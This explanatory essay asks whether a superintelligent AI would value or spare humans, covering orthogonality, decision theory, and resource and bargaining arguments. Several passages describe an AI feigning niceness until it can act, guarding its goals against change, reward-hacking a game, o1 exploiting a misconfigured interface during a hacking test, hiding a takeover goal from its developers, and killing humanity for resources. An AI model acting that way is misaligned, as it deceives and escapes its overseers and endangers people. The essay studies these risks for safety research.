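# Would a Goal-Directed Superintelligence Value Humans, and How Do Minds Value Other Minds?

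## What does it mean for one mind to value another?

A superintelligence is an AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking useful for reaching goals. For more than twenty years, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over whether such a system would keep humans alive, and whether it would do so because they were useful or because it cared about them. The argument depends on the older question of what it takes for any mind to value another.

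In September 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which caused confusion among them (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The official American term therefore covers ordinary chatbots, such as those that help with homework. Researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, defines it as a system whose intellectual performance vastly exceeds any human's in all relevant domains. A genetically engineered organism could meet this definition, but the debate about human survival is mostly about machines.

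### Goals and expected utility

Most of the arguments concern goal-directed agents, systems that choose actions by how well they expect the results to satisfy their goals. Saying that such a system "wants" something doesn't imply that it has feelings. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, defines a system's goals, roughly, as whatever motivates its behaviour. He thinks a thin notion of goals, on which they just describe patterns in what a system does, fits both present AI and imagined future systems. A chess program, for example, wants to win in this sense.

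Decision theory is the usual mathematical model of goal-directed choice. It gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how well that outcome satisfies the agent's goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines an act's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. For example, a factory controller whose only goal is making paperclips might have to choose between two machines. The old one is certain to make 1,000 today. The new one has a 60% chance of making 2,000, and otherwise jams and makes none.

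- Old machine: 1.0 × 1,000 = 1,000
- New machine: 0.6 × 2,000 + 0.4 × 0 = 1,200

The controller starts the new machine. Suppose the machine also gives off fumes that harm the staff. Unless sick workers make fewer paperclips, the harm doesn't change the controller's calculation. Even with complete information about how the fumes damage lungs, the controller would give the staff's health no weight beyond its effect on output.

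### A horse for work and a horse for affection

A farmer keeps a horse to pull his plough. He feeds it, shelters it and pays the vet, and he would be sorry to lose it, much as he would be sorry to lose a good tractor. His neighbour keeps a horse because she is fond of it. The two horses look equally well kept, but if both go permanently lame, only the neighbour still has her reason to keep buying hay.

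The farmer's horse has instrumental value for him because he values it as a means to something else he wants. The neighbour's horse has final value for her because she wants it, and wants it to do well, for its own sake. Real owners often value their horses in both ways, and one kind of valuing can grow into the other. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake, though they may not like children much at the time.

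Bostrom uses the distinction to warn that a superintelligence's good conduct can be poor evidence of how it will act later. A superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi would serve people if its makers arranged for that to be the best way to get more digits. But if it could later calculate more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point about the paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an AI with an alien goal, which wants only as many paperclips as possible. One policy open to it is "Pretend to be nice (for now)".

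No engineer would deliberately build either machine. The worry is about misaligned AI, meaning an AI whose final values differ from those its makers intended. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, compares the makers to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and forgot that he also wanted to eat. Heylighen argues that people rely on most of their values without noticing them, so nobody can write out the full list for a machine. A milder version of the problem already occurs when programmers reward a video-game system for points, hoping that it will learn to play well, and the system instead finds an exploit and moves in circles indefinitely, collecting points. Dung cites several similar cases, in which a system very skillfully pursues something nobody wanted.

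### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom argues that intelligence would not necessarily correct such mistakes. A mind clever enough to outwit humanity could still fail to see that paperclips are pointless. His orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and he pictures intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. Müller and Cannon (2022) identify the thesis as one of two premises in the standard argument that AI threatens human existence. The other is that AI may reach a level at which humans lose control of it.

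The case for the thesis begins with Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any end. Yudkowsky gives the example of aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip that humans produce. People could work out what to do in the usual way, by asking how many paperclips a plan would yield and whether another plan would yield more. Both are factual questions, and an agent that wants paperclips without being paid can be just as good at answering them. The weak form of the thesis is that such an agent exists among all possible designs. The strong form adds that the agent needs no distortion or blind spot in its thinking to keep wanting paperclips.

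Bostrom allows some marginal exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception is a reason to expect a superintelligence to value humans.

Müller and Cannon argue along the lines of a more serious objection, that humans can ask whether their goals are worth having, so a superintelligence should be able to do so too, and do it better. Dung accepts that it could, and that it might even write the best ethics papers in the world, but he thinks it may have no motive to act on them. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would judge a change of goal by that goal, and the change would mostly mean fewer paperclips. Some philosophers reply that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being moved to do it. About 41% of the specialists in a 2020 survey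 that Dung cites accepted or leaned towards some form of this view. Dung reads the view as settling only what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If an AI said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the view would imply only that its judgement was not sincere, which Dung says "is not comforting."

Dung's reply about morality seems right as far as it goes, and it also applies to minds. A superintelligence could understand what a person feels and wants better than the person's family does, and that understanding would be equally useful for helping the person and for deceiving them.

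The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, though people often read more into it. Nothing follows from it about which minds people will build. In a footnote, Bostrom separates the logical possibility of a pairing of intelligence and goal from the practical ease of producing it. Yudkowsky stresses that the thesis implies the possibility of a kind AI just as much as that of a paperclip maximiser, and that it neither requires every design to suit every goal nor makes all moralities equally good. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version than Bostrom's, beginning with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in this universe. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that it is easy to slide from "few pairings are impossible" to "all pairings are about equally likely", and finds that Armstrong's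 own wording can be read the second way. Supporting the second claim would require evidence about how people actually make AI. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a weaker claim, that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, human welfare included.

Some recent critics are concerned with which goals minds are likely to have. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that competition among agents favours goals that make use of intelligence and keep options open, so over time minds would drift away from goals like making paperclips, though not towards human morality. Heylighen holds that language models, the systems behind chatbots, absorb human values along with human knowledge because both are in the text they learn from. He also doubts that any real intelligence could do without values of this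 sort, since a mind with no sense of what is relevant would be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities. That last argument is about what is possible, but it shows at most that a workable mind needs some rough sense of what matters, and it is hard to see why that would have to include concern for people.

### What concern can aim at

Even if an AI has a final value that refers to humans, that value might be very unlike affection. The neighbour who loves her horse wants it alive, healthy and content, lets it wander where it likes within reason, and would not accept a photograph in its place. These are separate aims, and another kind of mind might have only one of them. Any one alone would permit things that she would find horrible.

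| What the concern aims at | What would satisfy it | What it would permit |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some humans stay alive | Keeping them in misery, or in cages |
| Welfare | Human lives go well | Giving them no say in how |
| Preferences | Humans get what they want | Handing them things that harm them |
| Freedom to act | Humans run their own affairs | Standing by while they come to grief |
| A record or idea | An archive or likeness of humanity | A world with no living humans |

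Some philosophers think that a life goes well exactly when the person's preferences are satisfied, so promoting someone's welfare and satisfying their preferences are the same aim. For most people, the two differ often enough to cause quarrels. Heylighen asks whether an AI that must avoid harm should refuse to tell someone where to buy marijuana or junk food. An AI concerned with welfare might well refuse, while one concerned with preferences or freedom would tell them.

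A badly specified goal could easily produce concern for a record or idea. Heylighen retells a fable of Yudkowsky's in which programmers ask a superintelligence to maximise human happiness. It measures happiness by counting smiling faces, finds that molecule-sized smileys take the fewest resources to make, and fills the universe with them. The machine's final value is connected to human welfare, but the machine values only a picture.

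Concern can also vary in how many minds it covers and how much it values each one. A person may love one horse and feel nothing for those on the next farm, and an AI might care only about its makers, about everyone alive, or about anything that can suffer. An AI that values a person's life as much as a thousand paperclips will save that person if it has to give up nine hundred paperclips to do so, but not if it has to give up eleven hundred. Its concern for the person is real, but whether it helps them depends on how much else the AI would have to give up.

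Another question is whether an agent would keep its concern for others after thinking hard about its own values and gaining the power to change them. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he is against murder now and can foresee that the pill would lead him to commit it. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximiser would refuse a pill that made it kind. This suggests that agents tend to protect their final values, whether or not we welcome those values.

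One of the exceptions could be bad for humans. Bostrom points out that an agent may drop part of its goals when storing or processing that part takes a lot of resources relative to the chance that it will ever make a difference. A mind that cared only faintly about humans, and seldom had occasion to consult that concern, might drop it for this reason. People often let their own values drift without much distress, so they are an uncertain guide to whether other minds would preserve theirs.

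### Newcomb's problem

An agent's values and beliefs do not quite settle what it will do. The probability of an outcome can depend on how the agent acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, forgetting that studying makes him more likely to pass. Decision theorists agree that he is mistaken, but they disagree about what it means, in general, for a probability to depend on an act.

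*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses Newcomb's problem as a test case. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist who devised it. In the paper's version, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The predictor has left, and the contents of the boxes will not change.

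- **Causal decision theory:** the agent asks what her act will bring about. Nothing she does now can alter the contents, and both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, so she takes both.
- **Evidential decision theory:** the agent asks how good an outcome she could expect on learning that she had acted in a certain way. News that she took one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and news that she took both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so she takes one.
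- **Functional decision theory:** the agent treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure, which the predictor has modelled, and asks which output would turn out best. If the procedure yields "one box", the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen it, so she takes one.
- **Updateless decision theory:** the agent follows the policy that looked best before she learned which situation she was in. A policy of taking one box does best by that standard, so she takes one.

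Wei Dai proposed the updateless theory in a 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, it differs from the causal and evidential theories in how the agent uses new information. For example, if the second box is transparent too and the agent can see the million inside, an evidential agent takes both boxes because it already knows what they contain. Functional and updateless agents still take only the second box, because agents with that policy are the ones who tend to find a million in it.

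Philosophers are divided, but most decision theorists favour taking two boxes. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 31% of 1,071 philosophers endorsed one box and 39% endorsed two, while among 48 decision theorists the figures were 21% and 73%. Defenders of two boxes say that the problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons, and that a theory whose followers reliably end up poorer is flawed. A decision theorist who refereed their paper for a journal disagreed and published the objections as *On Functional Decision Theory*. The referee calls the theory's advice in the transparent case "insane" and complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to work out what would follow if a fixed mathematical function had given a different answer. The gap is real, and they themselves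 treat it as the theory's main open question.

The same referee distinguishes caring about others from following a particular decision theory, which matters more here than how many of Newcomb's boxes an agent takes. Two people who could each gain by betraying the other will both hold back if each minds the other's loss as much as her own, without needing a new decision theory. The referee would build a successful agent as a causal decision theorist who cares what happens to others, and such an agent would still take both boxes. Another agent might take one box, and keep its side of a bargain with anyone able to predict it, while caring about nobody. Several of the arguments that a superintelligence would spare humans are about how it would reason when others can predict it, and they are meant to work even for an AI that cares about nobody.

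## What would a superintelligence indifferent to humans do with them?

Nate Soares expects that an AI truly indifferent to humans, and to sentient life generally, would destroy humanity if it could pursue its goals better with more resources. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he explains why he thinks such an AI would have several reasons to do this even without a grudge against humans, and why any one of them would be enough.

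### Fuel, sunlight, rivals and horses

Living things store energy that an AI could use. Soares recalls, from a calculation he made years ago and hasn't rechecked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. With more energy early on, an AI could think faster or launch its first space probes sooner. Because the universe is expanding, every delay puts some distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

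Living things hold little energy compared with the Sun's output. By Soares's figure, burning every living thing would yield about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth in ten days, and the Sun as a whole puts out that much in less than half a millisecond. Soares replies that the AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, and that the biosphere is worth harvesting as long as it yields more energy than harvesting it uses.

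Building a Dyson sphere around the Sun would kill people even if the AI never touched them. A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of collectors that captures nearly all of a star's light, so Earth would freeze over.

Having just built one superintelligence, humans might also build another, which could threaten the first even if humans themselves could not. Soares thinks an AI would find it easier to take humans apart than to watch them all indefinitely while they tried to evade surveillance.

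People are far more powerful than cows and have not killed them all, which is an objection to the idea that an indifferent superintelligence would kill humans. Soares answers that people keep cows because nobody can yet turn a cow's materials into something more useful. Once laboratories can grow meat cheaply, the number of cows may collapse, as the number of horses did after the car arrived. Similarly, an AI might trade with humans only until it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that works without pay.

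Many horses are still around because some people like having them. Soares accepts that humans would likewise be safe with an AI that enjoyed their company more than whatever it could make from their parts, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to build one.

### What sparing humans would cost

Paul Christiano, a researcher who also works on making AI safe, replied underneath the essay that Soares should have used numbers. Christiano guesses that an AI could increase its resources by between a billionth and a trillionth by killing humans. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay. If an AI expanded its industry as fast as possible, it would wreck the climate and kill a great many people as a by-product, long before a Dyson sphere became a threat. He guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI down by closer to a month than a year.

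The two guesses are roughly consistent. Galaxies move out of reach over billions of years, and a month is about a hundred-billionth of ten billion years, which is within his range. He considers the energy in the biosphere negligible compared with the delay.

To show how little a trillionth is, Christiano applies it to the human economy:

- World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, or $10¹⁴.
- A billionth of that is 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁹ = $100,000 a year.
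- A trillionth is 10¹⁴ × 10⁻¹² = $100 a year.

The lower figure is equivalent to humanity giving up $100 a year in total. Christiano says most societies would pay much more than that for things such as preserving the environment and showing respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to the danger of a rival AI. A moderately advanced civilisation could devote much less than a trillionth of its resources to security and have almost nothing to fear from humans. Carl Shulman, who agrees with him on nearly all of this, adds that even several superintelligent guards for every living person would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

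These fractions describe the long run. When an AI first takes over, Earth may be all it has, and humans take up much of it. Even if eight billion people lived as densely as the people of Bangladesh, they would occupy about 4% of the land, not counting farms. Christiano counts this early burden as part of the month's delay, so a lot depends on the one-month figure, which is a guess.

A month's delay could also mean a large loss if several AIs were fighting. Going a few days faster hardly changes what AIs can gain as a group, but it might let one of them seize a much larger share than its rivals. Christiano considers such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, which would make a long struggle over resources unlikely. Christiano's estimate that an AI would give up little by sparing humans is therefore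 more secure in the future Soares expects.

### The billionaire's $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) argues that a superintelligence would not spare Earth just because it would lose little by doing so. He is responding to some enthusiasts for faster AI development, who argue that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so an AI that left a gap for Earth in its Dyson sphere would lose that fraction of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault will not send you that much just because he can afford it.

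Commenters pointed out that Arnault has donated around $100 million, more than a million times the $77. Another commenter noted that Yudkowsky had counted only the Sun. If the AI can also use the rest of the reachable universe, Earth's sunlight becomes a share of its wealth perhaps 10²⁰ times smaller, and the equivalent sum falls from $77 to less than a billionth of a billionth of a dollar.

Neither point makes the argument from size work. Yudkowsky says that Arnault gives to causes he cares about, and that even if he spent $77 each on things chosen at random, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them. There are far more things than that to spend $77 on. Arnault could buy a very expensive cookie, but in Yudkowsky's view, whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

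Humanity differs from a random cause, though, because it already exists, it built the AI, and it would be asking to keep its sunlight rather than asking for a gift. One commenter thinks Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. Another imagines a later AI replying that its own predecessors have a better claim to charity than humans do, and that humans set aside very little for chimpanzees. Both replies concern what the AI would care about. Yudkowsky's argument works against the claim that an AI would spare humans simply because the solar system is large, but it can't show that an AI would lack even a slight wish to keep them.

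The argument also assumes that some superintelligence would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky points to OpenAI's 2024 model o1. During a hacking test, the program o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. o1 searched the network, found a badly configured control interface, and used it to launch a new copy of the program that printed the answer. Yudkowsky argues that training an AI to solve hard problems also trains it to persist like this, and that if a company did build an easygoing AI, it or a competitor would then build a more profitable one.

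AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, is an awkward case for Yudkowsky. The professional player Michael Redmond has found that it often gives away points near the end of games it is already winning. AlphaGo tries to win, and a victory by half a point satisfies that goal completely. So a highly skilled system can pass up available gains if its goal can be fully satisfied. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI with a hundred messy goals would probably have at least one that it could always satisfy a little better with more energy. That seems likely, and one such goal would be enough to give the AI a reason to keep seeking energy.

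### Can humans pay their way?

Humans might try to buy the sunlight. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, the more productive country needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while the other needs 10 hours for each batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, the first needs 26 hours and the second needs 50. If the first makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

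The arithmetic of comparative advantage applies only if both countries continue to exist. A horse can have a comparative advantage in pulling carts and still earn less than the price of its hay. A superintelligence would gain from leaving Earth its sunlight only if Earth could use that light to produce more of what the superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could produce with it, which would be strange.

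In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) offers a more hopeful model. His AI gives human welfare no weight. It wants paperclips, for which it needs zinc that humans own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson works through four situations, describing each as worse for humans than the one before.

| Humans' position | What holds the AI back | When this works | What humans get |
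|---|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Fines, limits on electricity or computing | Punishing costs them less than the theft does | The market price |
| They can move to a rival AI's territory | It would lose their future output | The AI is patient | They lose part of their output |
| One AI rules and nobody can leave | It wants them to keep producing | The AI is patient | They lose part of their output |
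| The AI has one chance to take | They make very little until it pays in advance | The AI will wait for delivery | The agreed payment |

The situation with one ruling AI is closest to most people's idea of a superintelligence. Let *S* be what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each later year from people who have lost their reason to work, and *T* what it gets each year by taking only part, as a tax. The discount factor δ measures patience: it is the value the AI puts today on one unit of zinc next year, as a fraction of a unit now. The AI taxes when

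δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100 tonnes, *s* is 20 and *T* is 60, the AI taxes when δ is at least 40/80, or one half. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet such a threshold easily, because it can keep backup copies of itself and most of its life lies in the future. It would then rule like a sensible autocrat, who leaves his subjects enough to keep them productive. Thompson accepts that this could mean slavery, with humans given food and healthcare for as long as these increased output.

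The result depends on humans being hard to replace. If the AI could seize the mines and run them with machines that produced 70 tonnes a year, then *s* would be 70, and the AI would tax only if its discount factor δ were at least 40/30. A discount factor can't be greater than one, so even the most patient AI would take everything. Patience might even hurt humans, since a patient AI has more reason to invest in the machines.

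Thompson defends his assumption with comparative advantage. He suggests that a superintelligence's thinking is so valuable that it would rather work on interstellar engineering and leave zinc mining to humans. But it could build a much simpler machine to mine the zinc, just as people built machines to do the work of horses.

When the AI has one chance to take from humans, they produce only enough to live on. There is little to steal, so the AI has to pay first if it wants more. By the model's payoffs, humans do better in this situation than under the autocrat because the AI pays them. But the model includes no way for the AI to force people to work, even though Thompson's discussion of slavery suggests that it would have one.

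Thompson only briefly discusses an AI that needs nothing from humans. He says it would have little reason to steal from them but might do them great harm as a side effect, as a factory does when it poisons a river. Humans could then pay it to stop, and the worse the harm, the more they would be willing to offer. But they would have to offer something the AI wanted and could neither make nor take, and Soares's argument is about an AI for which no such thing exists.

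### Settling instead of fighting

The trouble humans could cause might deter a superintelligence from killing them. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that the United States could easily conquer Costa Rica but doesn't because the conquest would be more trouble than it was worth. People would resist an AI that tried to kill them for their atoms, and other AIs might stop trusting it. The atoms are worth very little, so even a little trouble could outweigh the gain. Others replied that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone before any fight began, with almost no effort, and that extra energy at the start could be worth whole star systems later.

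In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein examines the general argument for settlement using a standard model from political science. Two sides dispute a pot of resources, and war destroys part of it. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and the war would destroy 20% of the pot, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the pot to each. Any division that gives each side more than 40% is better for both than war.

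Wars happen anyway, and Goldstein thinks their usual causes would be especially strong between humans and AIs. The two sides might disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its chances at 90% while humans still put theirs at 50%. The AI will now want at least 72% of the pot and humans at least 40%, which adds up to more than 100%. Humans and AIs have no past wars with each other that could correct either estimate, and many humans would find it hard to take such an opponent seriously.

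Even if humans and the AI agreed about the odds, they might not trust each other to keep a bargain. An AI that is growing stronger can accept a fair division today and demand a new one next year. Humans who foresee this have a reason to attack early, which gives an AI that expects the attack a reason to strike first. Some of the things they would most want to bargain over, such as an off-switch or the AI's right to improve itself, would change who was stronger.

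Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human levels of power. He says bargaining models don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills, because conflict does less damage as one side becomes vastly stronger. In the bargaining model, the least humans would accept is what they expect to get by fighting. That amount approaches zero as their chance of winning does, and if the AI can win without damage, it has no reason to offer more.

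*Agenda*, a proposal for making deals with misaligned AIs, is more optimistic about cases just short of that limit. An AI with a 20% chance of taking over might agree to stay peaceful in return for 20% of the future. One with a 99.9% chance might leave humans 0.1% of the reachable universe to avoid the small risk of losing. That share would be a billion times larger than a trillionth, but *Agenda* also says that humans who had to accept it would already have failed catastrophically at making AI share their goals.

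Neither deal could happen today. An AI that admitted it wanted to take over would expect its developers to shut it down, so it does better by hiding that goal. *Agenda* suggests a long record of kept promises, along with secure negotiations between trusted delegates whose memories both sides then erase. It also concedes that nobody can commit humanity as a whole to anything.

Some defenders of peaceful coexistence think the law could keep the peace between AIs and humans, as a treaty would. Even a completely selfish man usually obeys the law, because he wants to avoid prison and needs people to do business with him. Selfish AIs might likewise get rich through trade and respect human property, for fear that a precedent for robbing the weak would one day be used against them. A critic in the same discussion objects that AIs would end up producing everything while humans lived on the income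 from what they owned, and the AIs would need only agree among themselves to stop paying. The reply was that many AIs would be fairly limited themselves and could not be sure they would be spared. That uncertainty might protect humans while there are many AIs of unequal strength, but not if one AI dominates or if all the strong ones can trust each other.

### When the price is almost nothing

Soares and Christiano disagree less than their exchange might suggest. Soares says he was explaining only what happens if an AI is utterly indifferent to humans, and after Christiano replied he added a note saying so at the top of the essay. Christiano accepts that such an AI could kill everyone for resources. But he thinks complete indifference is a less likely cause of human extinction than war between AIs, or than an AI with a preference that conflicts with human survival, such as wanting Earth in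 particular as a giant data centre or not liking humans very much.

If sparing humans takes a trillionth of an AI's resources, an AI willing to devote a billionth to them would have a thousand times what it needed. Christiano thinks that AIs may well be this slightly kind, and that they have other weak reasons to spare humans, such as the chance of dealing with someone else who values them. But an equally faint preference for a world without humans would be enough for an AI to kill them.

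Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. He expects it to satisfy that concern with an improved imitation, much as people who preserve a wilderness might redesign it to suit their own tastes, and he counts the result as death. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for his and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone." They attribute this to what the AI would want, not to how much it would give up by sparing us. Yudkowsky himself estimated that leaving Earth its sunlight would be like giving up $77 from a fortune of $170 billion.

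## Would uncertainty about the universe give it reasons to keep humans?

An AI that cares nothing for humans might still use a very small share of its resources to keep them alive if it can't rule out needing them later. It doesn't know what problems it will face in a million years, or whom it will meet in space. These reasons are selfish and work through ordinary cause and effect, since living humans might one day help the AI get something it wants or avoid a danger.

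### Paying to wait

A landowner who can't decide whether to fell an old wood may leave it standing, even though timber looks like the better bet today, because she can still fell it later but can't undo the felling. Economists call what she gains by waiting option value. Sparing humanity likewise lets an AI change its mind later, which it couldn't do after killing everybody.

*Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future superintelligence, similarly argues that an AI planning to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now, so it has good reason to keep its options open in the meantime.

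Waiting would lose the AI some resources, mainly because sparing humans might delay its industry by a month or so. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, puts the loss at well under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, and Christiano's estimate is similar. Suppose the loss is a full billionth, and the AI sees one chance in a million of discovering a use for living humans that would add 1% to everything it ends up with.

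- Expected gain from waiting: 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸, or one hundred-millionth
- Cost of waiting: 10⁻⁹, or one billionth

The AI waits because the expected gain is ten times the loss from waiting. If the payoff stayed the same but the chance of getting it fell below one in ten million, the AI would stop waiting.

If an AI were so impatient that a month's delay would lose it a millionth of what it wanted, it would need better odds, and would wait only for a chance of at least one in ten thousand. Greenblatt lists impatience among the conditions under which weak reasons to spare humans would fail, along with a race between AIs that can't agree to slow down. Christiano also fears such a race.

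The chance of finding a use for humans will also shrink as the AI learns more, since every century in which it doesn't find one is evidence that none exists. But most of the AI's losses from keeping humans come at the start. Once its industry has spread beyond Earth, it would gain much less by killing them.

The figure for the resources needed to keep humans is a guess, and the other figures in the example are invented. An AI could just as well see a one-in-a-million chance that humans would someday make it lose 1% of everything, and the two chances would then cancel out.

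A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objects that a billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends all her fruit money on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Greenblatt answers that by slight caring he means caring enough to give up that billionth. This works for an AI that slightly values humans for their own sake, but an AI that values them only as a means would have to expect them to contribute at least as much to its goals as the galaxy would.

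### What could it learn from humans?

A superintelligence might keep humans for the information they provide. Humans are the only known species to have evolved by natural selection and built a technological civilisation, and aliens may have a similar past. On one version of the argument, even an AI that wanted only to maximise the number of gold atoms would study its own origins closely, to predict aliens who might threaten its gold.

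Critics of this version reply that a single generation of people would supply more than enough data. The AI could also study other AIs, animals, or creatures it had designed for the purpose, and it could run experiments on them, which nobody can do with history. The argument's defender thinks humans would remain a useful clue for billions of years. Even if that is true, studying them would have to be a better use of resources than anything else the AI could think of. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write more generally that humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem."

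Keeping records of humans would take far fewer resources than keeping humans alive. Greenblatt guesses that keeping humans only as uploads, which are working computer models of their brains, might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. If uploads would serve the AI's purpose in 99 of every 100 cases where living humans would, then keeping the living humans too adds only a hundredth of the expected gain in the example. That is 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of what the AI would give up to keep them, so it no longer waits.

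*Epistle to the Successor* allows that the AI might be able to bring humanity back, though this would probably take a lot of resources. An AI that kept good enough scans and genomes would not see extinction as completely irreversible, even though everyone now alive would still be dead. Living people have an advantage over most records because they can answer questions that nobody thought to ask when the records were made. But a detailed enough upload could do this too.

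Even if the AI wanted living humans, it might not want many. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a reply to an essay that pleads for humanity's preservation, accepts that there are valid reasons to keep some people, but not "anywhere near our present numbers". *Living with AGI* describes such an outcome, in which people survive as tightly managed pets or as "biological insurance". Humanity's option value could therefore give the AI a reason to keep only a small fraction of the people now alive.

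Aliens might want humans even if the AI didn't. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepts that an AI might plausibly save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. Another commenter asks why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want a human zoo, and suggests that there may be many aliens, so some might want one even if the average alien doesn't. Greenblatt also lists payment by aliens as a possible reason for an AI to spare people. He gives about an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to spare them, but that figure also covers the AI's own preferences and several stranger kinds of bargain.

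### Hanson's expanding aliens

How seriously an AI should take the possibility of alien customers or enemies depends on how common aliens are. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate this from a few facts, including that nobody has seen any aliens. They model "grabby" civilisations, which spread through space at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them.

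In the model, life had to get through several very unlikely steps to reach the human level. If there are *n* steps, the chance that life on a planet completes them all within time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle estimate, so a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 2⁶ = 64 times the chance. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. Most civilisations should therefore appear long after ours, which makes humans look surprisingly early.

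The proposed explanation is that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe. Nobody could then evolve later under an empty sky, so anyone who sees one must be early. The empty sky also suggests that these civilisations spread fast. Slow ones would show up as huge altered patches in the sky. Those moving at more than half the speed of light would mostly stay out of view until shortly before they arrived, and by then they would usually have prevented any observers from evolving.

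On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Earth's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In one scenario, with six steps and expansion at half the speed of light, there is a 1% chance of a meeting within 19 million years.

The model also changes how much a superintelligence would give up by sparing humans. A billionth of 30 million galaxies is 3% of one galaxy, or at most three million stars at the model's average of 100 million stars per galaxy.

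Some researchers doubt that the sky is such good evidence. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand without making conspicuous changes, so some could already be spreading through regions that look empty. Hanson and colleagues consider a similar possibility, under which they can't infer the aliens' speed from the empty sky. An AI could worry about neighbours without believing either account, as long as it couldn't rule them out. But it would have much better telescopes than humans do and a long time to use them, so it might resolve some of the doubt.

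Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about whether two grabby civilisations would fight or keep peaceful borders when they meet. In *Non-Grabby Legacies*, Hanson suggests that a civilisation that never expands could still help others in such a meeting, by leaving stories that help them guess how strangers will react or by broadcasting messages that help the two sides coordinate as they approach. He doesn't seem to find this legacy very exciting. It also gives an AI little reason to keep the storytellers alive, since their stories would survive without them.

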